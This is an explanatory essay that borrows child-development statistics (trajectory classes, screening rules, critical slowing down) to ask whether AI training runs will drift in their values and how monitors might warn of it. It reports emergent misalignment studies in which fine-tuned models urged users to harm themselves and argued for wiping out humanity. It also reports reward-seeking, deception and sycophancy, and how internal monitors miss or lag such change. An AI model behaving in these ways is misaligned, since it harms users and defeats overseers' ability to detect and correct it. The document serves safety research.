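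The Brazilian study by Martins-Silva, Bauer and colleagues (2023), *Early risk factors for conduct problem trajectories from childhood to adolescence*, found that four classes fitted better than three or five. Members' average probability of belonging to their assigned class was between 0.78 and 0.93, above the usual minimum of 0.70. The team had expected persistent problems to be more common in a city with high rates of violence, but they were less common than in most earlier studies.

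The share of children assigned to a trajectory class depends on the rating scale, the cut-offs and the number of classes as well as on the children, so researchers cannot treat it as a natural rate and apply it to another population. A statement such as "5% of training runs drift" would also need to specify the scale, cut-offs and number of classes before anyone could use it.

### Several classes from one population

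Growth mixture models can find several classes in a population that has only one. These models usually assume that scores within each class follow a bell curve. If the scores of a single population are skewed, with many children near zero and a long tail of higher scores, a narrow curve for the children near zero and a wide one for the tail fit better than a single curve, so the software reports two classes.

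A simplified calculation shows how little skew it takes to produce a false class. Suppose 1,000 children each have one score, and the scores follow an exponential distribution, which falls steadily from a peak at zero. The best single bell curve falls short of the true distribution by about 0.42 in log-probability per child, or 838 points on the BIC's scale. The penalty for adding a second class is 3 × ln 1,000 = 21 points, so the BIC favors adding one if it closes more than 2.5% of the gap. More children make the false class more convincing, because the gap grows in proportion to N and the penalty only with ln N.

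False classes also make the estimates within each class largely uninterpretable. They can mislead researchers about causes by hiding real predictors or producing spurious ones.

Researchers debated this problem in 2003. Bengt Muthén, who develops software for these models, argued that researchers can test whether a model reproduces the skew in the data and whether its classes differ in their causes and consequences. Robert Cudeck and Susan Henly argued that no statistical model is literally true. They thought that there is no correct number of classes, and that a model is worth using if it summarises or predicts well.

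Checks of the kind Muthén recommended give mixed support to the conduct-problem classes. Bauer and colleagues compared the classes with the young people's own reports. At age 14, the odds of antisocial behaviour in the persistent, adolescent-onset and childhood-limited classes were 2.6, 2.9 and 1.6 times those in the low class. By 18 the figures were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.6. In the Flemish cohort, all three classes were more aggressive than the low class at ages 17 to 20, but did not differ significantly from one another. Martins-Silva and colleagues found that most early risks were related to all three classes, usually most strongly to the persistent class, but violence or abuse in early childhood raised the odds of only persistent and childhood-limited problems. Most of this evidence fits the view that children differ in degree at least as well as the view that the classes are separate kinds of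 children.

Another reason for caution is that the same four courses keep recurring. *Alcohol use trajectories and the ubiquitous cat's cradle* observes that studies of drinking and drug use often find a low, a high, a rising and a falling group, even though the studies differ considerably. "Cat's cradle" describes the pattern the lines make on a graph, and Hammerton and colleagues also apply the term to the conduct-problem classes.

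Latent-class models can produce a cat's cradle from continuous differences, so finding the pattern repeatedly is not enough to confirm that distinct groups exist. According to Sterba and colleagues, when a group-based model approximates a population without groups, the classes look like parallel lines if individuals differ only in level. If individuals also differ in slope, some of the lines cross. A cat's cradle is a natural result when a few classes have to cover low and high starting points and falling and rising slopes.

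*Does group-based trajectory modeling estimate spurious trajectories?* lists four signs, taken from research on alcohol use, that differences are continuous:

- More classes always fit better than fewer.
- The classes run roughly parallel.
- Membership is spread across them roughly as in a bell curve.
- Individuals' ranking on related measures stays stable over time.

The south-west England data show the first sign, at least up to six classes, but not the third, because three-quarters of the children are in the low class.

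Cudeck and Henly's reply is often enough for a psychologist who only wants to summarise data, but a developer needs to know whether bad runs are the far end of a continuous spread or a separate class, because the two call for different amounts of testing. If the spread is continuous, there should be many mildly bad runs for every severe one, and a modest sample will probably include some of the mild ones. If bad runs form a separate class, a sample of good runs may give no evidence that they exist.

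### Whether anyone can foresee the class

Researchers usually identify classes from complete records, after the outcome is known. *Life-Course Desisters* (2003) tested whether childhood information would have been enough to identify them. It followed delinquent boys from Massachusetts reform schools from age 7 to 70, arguably the longest study of crime then conducted. Individual differences, childhood characteristics and family background did not predict the men's long-term course, and every group's offending eventually declined. Sampson and Laub (2005), who carried out the study, later argued with Nagin and Tremblay over whether trajectory groups are real.

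All of these boys were already delinquent, so the result does not mean that childhood information is useless in the general population. In Pelotas, violence or abuse in early childhood more than tripled the odds of being in the persistent class compared with the low class. But of the 183 children with this history, 18 were in the persistent class and 102 in the low class, so a factor can be strongly related to a class and still predict an individual child's class poorly.

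### Random seeds as individuals

If AI systems fall into classes, training runs that differ only in their random seed would form clusters. The seed determines the network's starting connections and usually the order or selection of its training examples.

An older experiment with simple game-playing agents shows how a random seed can affect what a system pursues. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, then replaced the line with two other objects. When these were a green line and a yellow gem, many agents went for the line and others for the gem, and most still navigated the maze competently.

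This happens because a screen makes yellow from red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either colour channel, and training rewards both methods equally. When agents had to choose between a red and a green line on a black background, they split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. A test with yellow lines would not have revealed this split, because every competent agent passes it.

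Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. If that is the true rate, 20 runs would have a 4% chance of including such an agent, and a researcher would need about 1,530 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one.

Language models can split into clearer clusters. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied this with Qwen2.5 models. Training a large model from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they randomised the final attention layer and the output layer of a finished model, then trained it further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. The results for the model with 0.5 billion parameters depended on the share of questions:

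- At 5%, most copies scored near zero on a multiple-choice test because they did not answer in the required format.
- At 10%, the copies formed two clusters, one near zero and one at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing.
- Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher.

Zhao and colleagues tested the split with Hartigan's dip test, which avoids the problem of false classes. It measures how far the data depart from the closest single-peaked distribution of any shape, so skew alone does not produce a positive result. They found a significant split at 10% (p < 0.001) even when they replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of error. However, the split is in an ability rather than a motivation, and the copies shared most of their starting network.

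The same work suggests how a series of releases could mislead a developer. In experiments on addition with hundreds of seeds, the chance that a run succeeded mostly rose gradually with model size, while the results of single runs could jump from one cluster to the other. If the share of runs that acquire a bad motivation rises from 5% at one model size to 15% at the next, a developer might train only one model of each size. About 81% of the time, neither will have the bad motivation, and the developer will see no sign that the risk has tripled.

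The available studies of values and safety have samples too small to reveal latent classes. Chang and colleagues had three seeds per recipe and *Training Natural Schemers* had four per environment, too few to distinguish two clusters from one wide spread.

Differences between seeds also change during training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how differently two runs predict the next word:

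difference = average of KL(p_s ‖ p_s′),

where p_s and p_s′ are the two runs' predictions, and KL is a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. Runs began with nearly uniform predictions, became sharply more alike, then sharply less alike, and finally drew together again slowly. Larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest never did. This gives some hope that large runs of one recipe end up similar. But rare words and words that carry content converged less reliably than common and grammatical ones, and agreement on everyday text says little about how a model acts when it could gain by lying.

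### Hidden states within a run

A latent-class model puts a run in one class for its whole course. A hidden Markov model lets it move between a few unobserved states. If z_t is the state at checkpoint t and x_t is what researchers measure there, then

P(x, z) = P(z_1) P(x_1 | z_1) × Π P(z_t | z_{t−1}) P(x_t | z_t),

where the product runs over all checkpoints after the first. Each state depends only on the one before it, and each measurement only on the current state.

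van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, fitted such models to 50 pretraining runs, ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run had 154 checkpoints, and the measurements were statistics of the network's connections, such as their overall magnitude. The team used five states, which was close to the best number by BIC at every size.

Almost all the runs passed through the states in the same order. The exceptions were two of the ten largest models, which entered one state too early, never made the usual next transition and fell back to earlier states. Both models' performance dropped suddenly. Their internal statistics had diverged from those of the other runs long before their test scores got worse.

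In a regression, the time spent in each state explained 99% of the variation in the largest networks' final scores, but with only ten runs and five states, unrelated predictors would explain about 44% on average. State models fitted to networks with 31, 70 or 160 million parameters also identified the two poor runs, while one fitted to the smallest networks did not.

However, the predictions were reliable only with at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, when 84% of the run was over. As with the Massachusetts men, the course was easier to recognise afterwards than to predict. The outcome measured was also skill rather than values. The closest measure to values was gender bias, which varied considerably between seeds, but the team attributes this variation mostly to unreliable tests.

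### How many clean runs are enough

Even without fitting classes, a developer can ask how common drift could be if no run has shown any. If a share p of runs drift, the chance that n independent runs all stay clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper 95% bound,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, none with drift | Upper 95% bound on the share that drift |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
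| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The bounds for 20 and 59 runs are the same as those for model families in the back-tests of growth curves. A frontier developer usually has only one full run of its largest model, so it can rule out almost nothing about the recipe. The figures also assume that the test always detects drift. If it misses half of the drifting runs, the bound for 20 clean runs doubles to 28%.

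A latent-class model needs even more runs, because it has to describe the bad class as well as detect it. If 5% of runs belong to that class, a sample of 20 runs has a 36% chance of containing none of them, and otherwise will usually contain one or two. By comparison, the smallest class that Bauer and colleagues rejected had 84 children.

Researchers could get more runs by training many small models. This could show what kinds of outcome a recipe can produce. The *PolyPythias* results suggest that some patterns carry over to larger models, but the share of runs in each class may not. Qwen2.5's 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded consistently with the same mixture that split runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model into two clusters. A bad class could likewise shrink as models get larger, or it could appear only in models large enough to form the motivation in question.

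Researchers could also repeat only post-training, starting each time from the same base model. This costs much less than repeating pretraining and covers the stages where expressed values change most. But all the copies would share whatever pretraining had left in the network, which in Chang and colleagues' work had a large effect on safety failures. If none of twenty copies drifted, that would put an upper bound on the rate of drift for that base model only.

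A developer might object that the recipe is beside the point, since only one model will go into use and it can be tested directly. Tests do show what that model favours now. Whether it will drift later depends on its class, and early scores help to identify the class only if the classes differ early. Suppose steady runs and runs that will drift have equally good scores at first. By the formula for class membership,

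P(will drift | good early scores) = π_drift,

the same probability as before the test. The model's own early record cannot supply π_drift, and one completed clean run leaves it anywhere up to 95%.

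## Early-warning models

If runs that will drift score as well early on as runs that will stay steady, a developer needs another sign to tell them apart, such as a minor fault that tends to appear before a serious one, or a change inside the network that comes before any change in behaviour. Researchers look for such signs in two ways. A screening rule flags an individual because earlier individuals with the same signs often developed a problem. Methods based on critical slowing down follow a single system and check whether it is recovering more slowly from small disturbances, which in some systems happens before an abrupt change.

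### Screening children

Of the children who will develop a disorder, the share that a screening rule flags is its sensitivity. Of the children who won't, the share it correctly leaves unflagged is its specificity. Parents of a flagged child usually want to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged children who really will develop the disorder. This depends on how common the disorder is:

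predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose 5% of 1,000 children will develop a disorder, and a rule has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%:

| | Will develop the disorder | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged children, or about 30%, will develop the disorder. This predictive value is low, even though the rule looks accurate, because healthy children are so numerous that a 10% error rate among them produces more false flags than there are true cases. If the prevalence were 1%, the predictive value would fall to 7%, and at 20% it would rise to 67%.

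The Brazilian cohort that Martins-Silva and colleagues followed gives a rough real example, although the team was studying risk factors, not designing a test. If a clinic had flagged the 183 children with a history of violence or abuse in early childhood, it would have caught 18 of the roughly 150 children in the class with persistent conduct problems. The rule's sensitivity would have been about 12%, its specificity 96% and its predictive value 10%. These figures treat class membership as certain and assume that the team knew nearly every child's history.

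### Why developers cannot calibrate a screening rule

Psychologists can choose a cut-off for today's children because they know how earlier children turned out as adults. To do the same, an AI developer would need many training runs that ended badly, many that ended well, and a reliable way to tell them apart. Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 bad runs. If 5% of runs go bad, the developer would have to complete about 1,200 runs to get that many.

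Howe (2026) points out in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* that frontier companies have only one run of each large model, and no comparison runs in which the feared change could not have happened. Measuring false alarms requires such runs. Developers also tend to stop or repair a run that looks bad, so they never learn whether it would have recovered without intervention. Psychologists have a milder version of this problem when a positive screen leads to treatment.

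The outcome is also harder to establish. A psychiatrist can eventually make an imperfect diagnosis of a disorder, but nobody can directly check whether a model's motivation changed. A developer who uses a later test score as the outcome will calibrate the rule to predict expressed values and any errors in that test.

Even a well-calibrated screening rule gives little information about timing. *Anticipating manic and depressive transitions in patients with bipolar disorder* observes that risk factors found by comparing groups reveal little about which patient will relapse, or when. A method that needs only one individual's record is appealing partly for this reason.

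### Slower recovery before an abrupt change

A ball at the bottom of a bowl rolls back when nudged, quickly while the sides are steep and slowly when the bowl has become shallow. Once the bowl is flat, the ball does not come back. An observer who can't see the bowl could still tell it was flattening because the ball would take longer to return.

Let x be a system's distance from its equilibrium and λ the rate at which it returns. Without disturbances,

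dx/dt = −λx, so x(t + Δt) = e^(−λΔt) x(t).

Now add an independent random disturbance with variance σ² in each interval between measurements:

x_{n+1} = φx_n + ε_n, with φ = e^(−λΔt).

Multiply both sides by x_n and take averages. The disturbance is unrelated to x_n, so its term disappears, and the covariance of successive measurements is φ times the variance. The correlation between one measurement and the next, called the lag-one autocorrelation, is therefore

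autocorrelation = e^(−λΔt).

The variance V must be the same from one measurement to the next, so V = φ²V + σ², which gives

V = σ² / (1 − e^(−2λΔt)).

With Δt = 1, the two indicators change as follows:

| Return rate λ | Time to recover halfway | Autocorrelation | Variance, in units of σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.90 | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.99 | 50 |

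As λ falls from 1 to 0.1, autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and variance rises almost fivefold. Both indicators matter because larger disturbances can also raise variance, without changing autocorrelation.

A simple model shows why λ should fall before a tipping point. Suppose dx/dt = μ − x², where μ stands for outside conditions. While μ is positive, the system has a stable equilibrium at √μ and returns to it at the rate λ = 2√μ. When μ reaches zero, the equilibrium disappears and x falls without limit. If μ falls slowly from 0.25 to 0, λ starts at 1. Halfway there, λ is still 0.71 and the autocorrelation has risen only to 0.49. The autocorrelation reaches 0.73 after 90% of the change in μ and 0.90 after 99%. The warning is therefore clearest near the end, and it helps only if conditions are changing slowly enough for someone to act.

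### Transitions that give no warning

The derivation assumes that the system approaches the tipping point gradually, that the disturbances are small, and that someone measures it often. Each assumption can fail:

- A large shock can push a system out of its equilibrium while it is still recovering quickly from small ones. Physicists call this noise-induced tipping.
- Conditions can change too fast for the system to keep up, even though it would have stayed stable under a slower change. This is rate-dependent tipping.
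- Measurements can be too far apart. With Δt = 50 instead of 1, a fall in λ from 1 to 0.1 raises the autocorrelation only from about 0 to 0.007, which nobody could detect.

Some gradual transitions are also hard to detect. In *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions*, Dylewsky, Kéfi and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to recognise approaching transitions in simulations of vegetation and magnets. The networks worked well on the kind of system they were trained on, but on other systems some did nearly as well and others did no better than chance. A rule a developer learned from small AI models might similarly fail on a large one, and only outcome data from large models could show whether it had.

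### Mood diaries

Psychiatrists became interested in critical slowing down because some episodes of mental illness seem to begin abruptly. *A network perspective on suicidal behavior* gives the example of hopelessness. A person who feels more hopeless than usual normally returns to their ordinary level soon, but would take longer near a tipping point.

An influential early study by van de Leemput and colleagues (2014) used repeated emotion ratings from healthy people and patients with depression. People whose ratings had higher autocorrelation and variance were more likely to shift later into or out of depression. The study compared people with one another, but the theory concerns change within one person. Some people's moods may always last longer than others', even with no tipping point nearby. *Early warning signals in psychopathology* used a similar design with adolescents, who rated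 their feelings ten times a day for six days and reported their symptoms a year later. Six days is long enough to estimate a person's autocorrelation but hardly long enough to detect a rise in it.

Researchers need much longer diaries to study a change within one person. *Anticipating the direction of symptom progression using critical slowing down* reanalysed the record of one person with a history of depression, who rated their mental state several times a day for almost eight months and relapsed during that time. An earlier analysis had found slowing before the relapse. The new paper examined whether the slowing also pointed towards worse symptoms, since slower recovery by itself doesn't show which way a system will change. The case is encouraging, but researchers can't estimate a false-alarm rate from one relapse in one person.

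Schreuder, Wigman and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating transitions in mental health in at-risk youth*, ran a larger test. They asked 122 young people at increased risk, with an average age of 23.6, to complete a questionnaire every day for six months. They then looked for rising autocorrelation in 36 negative mental states before sudden drops in mental health, and found it in 59% of the people who had a drop.

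A sensitivity of 59% is hard to interpret without the specificity, especially when many states are checked for a signal. If each of 36 states had an independent 5% chance of a false rise, and a rise in any one of them counted as a warning, 84% of people with no coming drop would receive a warning. The true figure would be lower because the states are related, but researchers still have to count alarms among people who stayed well.

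*Building an Early Warning System for Depression*, the plan for a large prospective study called WARN-D, says it "remains to be seen" which signals can predict depression. Researchers may also have tracked the wrong variables. According to *Mental disorders as networks of problems*, most of this work concerns emotions such as sadness, and little covers problems such as insomnia and fatigue.

### Epileptic seizures

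Disappointing results also occur when data are plentiful. In *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019) analyzed 2,056 hours of recordings from about 1,650 sites in the brains of 28 people, covering 105 seizures. They calculated autocorrelation and variance in windows of about 20 seconds, then compared the four hours before each seizure with the rest of the recording. To see what chance alone would produce, they repeated the comparison with 19 sets of shuffled seizure times.

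About one site in seven passed this test, and most of those sites showed faster recovery before a seizure. Only two or three people showed signs of slowing at 1% to 2% of their recording sites. Both indicators also followed a strong daily rhythm, which could hide a real warning. Analyzing shorter periods before the seizures gave similar results. Wilkat and colleagues suggest that seizures may come from noise-induced or rate-dependent tipping, or from changes across a network of brain regions that can't be seen at any single site.

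### Applying the method to a training run

Training runs fit the assumptions of early-warning models poorly. Switching from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimization changes the conditions in a single step, so there is no gradual approach to a transition. Checkpoints are also often too sparse. In *Value Drifts*, the largest shift in stance was over by the first checkpoint after fine-tuning began, so there was no series of measurements for calculating autocorrelation.

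Training can also produce a false signal. In a simplified account, each training step removes a fraction ηh of the network's distance from its current target, where η is the learning rate (the size of the steps) and h describes how steeply errors grow away from the target. The autocorrelation from one step to the next is 1 − ηh. Developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on. If ηh falls from 0.5 to 0.05 as a result, the autocorrelation rises from 0.5 to 0.95 even if no tipping point is near. The noise in each step also shrinks, so variance should fall, but a developer who watched only the autocorrelation could easily mistake its rise for a warning.

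AI researchers have one advantage over psychiatrists, who cannot safely push patients towards depression to see how quickly they recover. A developer could copy each checkpoint, disturb the copy with a little fine-tuning, continue the ordinary training, and count how many steps it takes for scores on the values test to return to normal. If recovery took steadily longer from one checkpoint to the next, that would be direct evidence of slowing. The learning rate would have to be the same in every trial.

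### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

The main test case for early warnings in AI is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task produces misbehaviour in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Later experiments produced the same effect with medical, financial and extreme-sports advice (*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, 2026).

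Emergent misalignment matters for the persistence claim because a model that shows good values on a test can stop showing them after training that seems unrelated to values. It also gives researchers a bad outcome that they can produce repeatedly and at a known time, which natural drift does not.

The effect is less consistent than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each. They compared every model with a copy trained on secure code to separate the effect from ordinary fine-tuning damage. Only two of the 12, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds, and three others did with one seed. A high early score did not protect a model, since models that started out better aligned tended to lose more alignment (a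 correlation of −0.60), although they may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved checkpoints during fine-tuning. On average, a model had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task before misalignment appeared, so a developer could often have stopped in time. But *Emergent Misalignment* (Park, Chauhan and Liu, 2026) reports that malicious answers began after only 3% to 4% of training during medical fine-tuning. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first measures how much of the task the model had learned and the second how much of the training had passed. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, the model had already learned 93% of the task at the last safe checkpoint, which was step 8 of 40. The models, data and tests also differed, so nobody can yet name a point in training before which a model is safe.

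### A disputed turning point

Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, reported that the change inside a model is abrupt. They left the original network unchanged and trained a very small add-on to it, in some cases little more than a pair of vectors. This made the path of training easy to follow. If v_t is one of these vectors at step t, the measure is

turn at step t = cos(v_{t+5} − v_t, v_{t−5} − v_t),

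where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two differences. The value is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line and +1 if it has reversed direction, so a spike marks a sharp turn. Turner and colleagues found such a turn at a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour. If this happened reliably, a developer could watch a few numbers instead of testing thousands of answers.

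In July 2026, Rao, Gong and colleagues tested the idea in *An Emergent Mirage* by training Qwen2.5-14B in cycles. Some copies were trained on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and others in the opposite order. The team reproduced emergent misalignment but not the reliable turning point. A spike around step 200 of the first phase did not coincide with the change in behaviour. Later phases had many peaks and troughs whether the model was getting better or worse. The size of the training updates gave no consistent signal either.

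In the same experiment, a superficial difference in answer length between the datasets largely explained the model's apparently rapid recovery. About 40 examples of safe advice were enough to realign the model, and a second round of risky advice then had little effect. A developer might have concluded that the model had become resistant to such training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the team matched their lengths, the model could become misaligned again.

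Rao and colleagues studied one model, mostly with one kind of advice, and measured misalignment with only eight questions. Their result shows that the sharp turn is not a dependable signal, but it does not rule out a different internal signal. Even a dependable turn would be a poor advance warning, because the formula requires the vector from five steps later, and the change may already have happened by then.

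Some of the apparent suddenness may also come from the scoring. Judges in these experiments usually rate an answer's alignment from 0 to 100 and count it as misaligned if it scores below 30. Suppose a model's average score falls by a steady 5 points per checkpoint, with individual answers spread around the average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
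|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 45 | 40 | 35 | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| Answers counted as misaligned | 0.1% | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% |

The counted rate rises from 2% to 84% in three checkpoints, although nothing sudden happened. The curve is again flat and then steep, and here the average score would have given an early warning, which the rate did not.

A single overall rate of misbehaviour can also hide which kind is developing. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in how often they showed particular behaviours. A warning rule calibrated on models that became abusive might therefore miss one that was becoming deceptive.

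### Signals that move before the test scores

Several researchers have found internal signals that clearly precede changes in a model's abilities, rather than its motivations. Much of this work studies grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and much later, quite suddenly, learns the general rule. Its training loss (its error on those examples) stays low between the two stages, so the loss can't be used to predict the change.

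Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, used the fact that the order of training examples matters more at some times than at others. Take two small batches of examples, A and B. Train a copy of the network on A and then B, and another copy on B and then A. The signal is

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ × ‖ηg_B‖),

where θ_AB and θ_BA are the two resulting sets of connections, and ηg_A and ηg_B are the sizes of the separate updates. D rose before the jump in ability in all 11 usable runs on a task of translating commands into actions, and in all 15 successful runs on a task about nested brackets. On the first task, a jump at step 10,000 would typically have about 7,800 steps of warning. The networks had at most about 1.5 million parameters, and nearly all the runs eventually succeeded, so they say little about false alarms.

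The indicator in Yang (2026), *Feature Lottery?*, has a serious problem with false alarms. It comes from the same family of mathematics as critical slowing down, and it estimates when a state with no distinct groups in the network's internal activity becomes unstable. In the main grokking experiment, the indicator crossed its critical value at about step 37, and the ability appeared at about step 8,900. The indicator crossed in all 15 runs, but the ability appeared in only 12. The other three were control runs that had not acquired it after 50,000 steps. As a screening rule for whether the ability would appear, the crossing therefore has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity. Yang could predict the outcome only by also using weight decay, a training setting that pulls the network's connections towards zero.

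Howe objects that researchers usually present early-warning indicators without scoring them as forecasts, and scores them for induction, the ability that lets a language model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in a text. Induction depends on a simpler component that looks back at the previous word. In 30 small models trained with the same settings but different seeds, the time this component formed predicted when induction would appear, with a rank correlation of 0.977 and a median lead of 975 steps, about 15% of training. A rule based on the loss ranked the runs equally well but gave a median of only 50 steps' notice.

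To measure false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not learn induction, either because their text contained no repetition or because the network had too few layers. The rule raised no alarms in these 15 runs. Howe then invented a language in which the simpler component was useful for something else, and the same rule raised a false alarm in all ten blocked runs. Adding a behavioural sign to the internal one removed the false alarms.

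In the same work's grokking experiments, the forecaster that best avoided false alarms under familiar training conditions gave no useful warning when Howe changed how the networks were trained. It relied on features that the change had altered. Developers of frontier models could face the same problem because they change their training methods with nearly every release.

To apply Howe's approach to values, a developer would need to know which internal component has to form before a motivation such as reward-seeking can develop. Howe notes that most worrying capabilities have no known precursor of this kind. The developer would also need comparison runs in which the motivation could not form, and nobody knows how to guarantee that.

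### Watching trait directions

A more direct approach is to watch the internal activity associated with a trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) compared OLMo-3-7B's activity when it wrote as an evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous character with its activity when it wrote as the opposite. The difference gives a direction for each trait. Usable directions existed after 0.22% of pretraining, and adding these early directions to the finished assistant's activity still made it express the trait. A monitor could therefore use roughly the same scale across much of a model's development, although the directions continued to change during pretraining. An early "evil" direction shows that the model can represent evil characters, which it needs to do to predict text about them, and is not evidence that the model itself is evil.

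Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a full monitor this way. They found directions for seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and acceptance of correction, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every ten steps of fine-tuning, they gave the model 115 neutral prompts and calculated

drift along trait k = (h_now − h_start) · d_k,

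where h is the average internal activity and d_k is the direction for the trait. A statistical model, calibrated on earlier runs, converted the seven numbers into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. The monitor flagged any checkpoint with a predicted rate above 6%.

On three datasets not used for calibration, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. It also worked on a harder comparison, in which the team trained models on either dangerous or harmless advice about extreme sports. In two of the models, the harmless advice shifted internal activity about two-thirds as far as the dangerous advice did, but the monitor still gave few false alarms.

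The monitor detected dangerous behaviour well but seldom gave advance notice. Across 24 dangerous runs, it fired before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four, so the median lead was zero. The five false alarms all came from runs that later became dangerous, so some may count as early warnings. Nghiem and colleagues recommend the monitor mainly for deciding when to run a full behavioural test, since it takes few resources to run.

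As with any screening rule, the share of its flags that are correct also depends on how common dangerous checkpoints are. Nearly half of the checkpoints in the experiment were dangerous, so 98% of the flags were correct. If only 1% were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same, about one flag in three would be correct. The error rates might also change. On a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the version that had worked best missed every dangerous checkpoint until the team recalibrated it with data from that model, and it still missed 16% afterward. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when monitoring began, presumably because it measures change from the starting point.

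One behavioural sign, invented facts, seems to come earlier. Park and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B every two steps as they trained it on data containing bad medical advice, and found that invented facts became common before malicious answers did. They put the lead at 18 to 22 checkpoints, but they also report that the inventions began at step 2 and the malicious answers at steps 14 to 16, a gap of only six or seven checkpoints. When they trained the model on bad mathematics, invented facts rose steeply while malicious answers stayed near zero, so a developer who treated inventions as a warning would have raised a false alarm.

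Other measures identify the problem only once it exists. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente had four models answer a moral questionnaire while playing different characters. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the models' ability to keep a character's answers consistent fell by 65% on average. They compared models before and after fine-tuning, so the result can help diagnose the problem but not show when it began.

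### Whether any signal has warned of a changed motivation

None of these signals has yet predicted a change in motivation. The signals that appear well in advance predict abilities in small networks, and the monitor of trait directions mostly detects misbehaviour as it appears. Even when a signal preceded the outcome, that outcome was a judge's rating of a model's answers, which measures expressed values rather than motivation.

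The training data was also harmful by design in the runs that went bad. A developer who knew that a dataset was full of dangerous medical advice would not need a monitor to predict trouble. Prediction is harder when the data looks acceptable, so a better test would be the o3 run in which reward-seeking grew during ordinary capabilities training. Researchers could choose a warning rule in advance, apply it to the early checkpoints, and see whether it fired before the contrastive measurements showed the change. They would also need runs in which reward-seeking stayed steady to count false alarms.

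Until someone does this, an alarm is still a good reason to investigate, because an extra audit does little harm compared with releasing a dangerous model. The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on the monitor's sensitivity. Suppose 5% of runs drift and a monitor has a specificity of 90%. A run without an alarm has about a 1% chance of drifting if the monitor's sensitivity is 80%, but a 5% chance, the same as without the monitor, if its sensitivity is only 10%.

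## Predicting values from the training process instead of past scores

Early-warning models look for signs of trouble in a training run that is already under way. A developer can also try the next stage of training on a copy of the model first and see how the copy's values change. Child psychologists cannot send the same seven-year-old to two schools and compare the resulting teenagers, so they compare different children and try to adjust for all the other differences between them.

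### Copying a model and changing one thing

Suppose a developer makes two exact copies of checkpoint c. One goes through training stage s and the other through stage s′, which differs in a single respect, such as one dataset. If y(c, s) is a copy's score on a values test after stage s, then

effect of the change = y(c, s) − y(c, s′).

Both copies carry the same effects of earlier training, so those effects cancel out when the copies are compared. Identical twins are the closest equivalent in child research, but twins have separate experiences from birth. Chance still affects the scores because training can sample different examples and answers each time, so the developer needs several copies on each side. If three copies trained with the dataset score 60, 62 and 64, and three trained without it score 78, 80 and 82, the dataset lowers the score by about 18 points, far more than chance alone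 seems to produce.

A growth-curve model predicts the next score from the earlier ones. A forecast based on the training process has a different form:

m(t + 1) = F(m(t), s),

where m is the system's motivation and s stands for the data, method and rewards of the next stage. For children, age is a fair substitute for s, because they mature on similar schedules and go through many of the same experiences in the same order. A stored checkpoint doesn't mature at all. Its connections stay as they are until someone trains it further, and the developer chooses that training. To ask whether a model's values will last is therefore to ask what the next stage will do to them.

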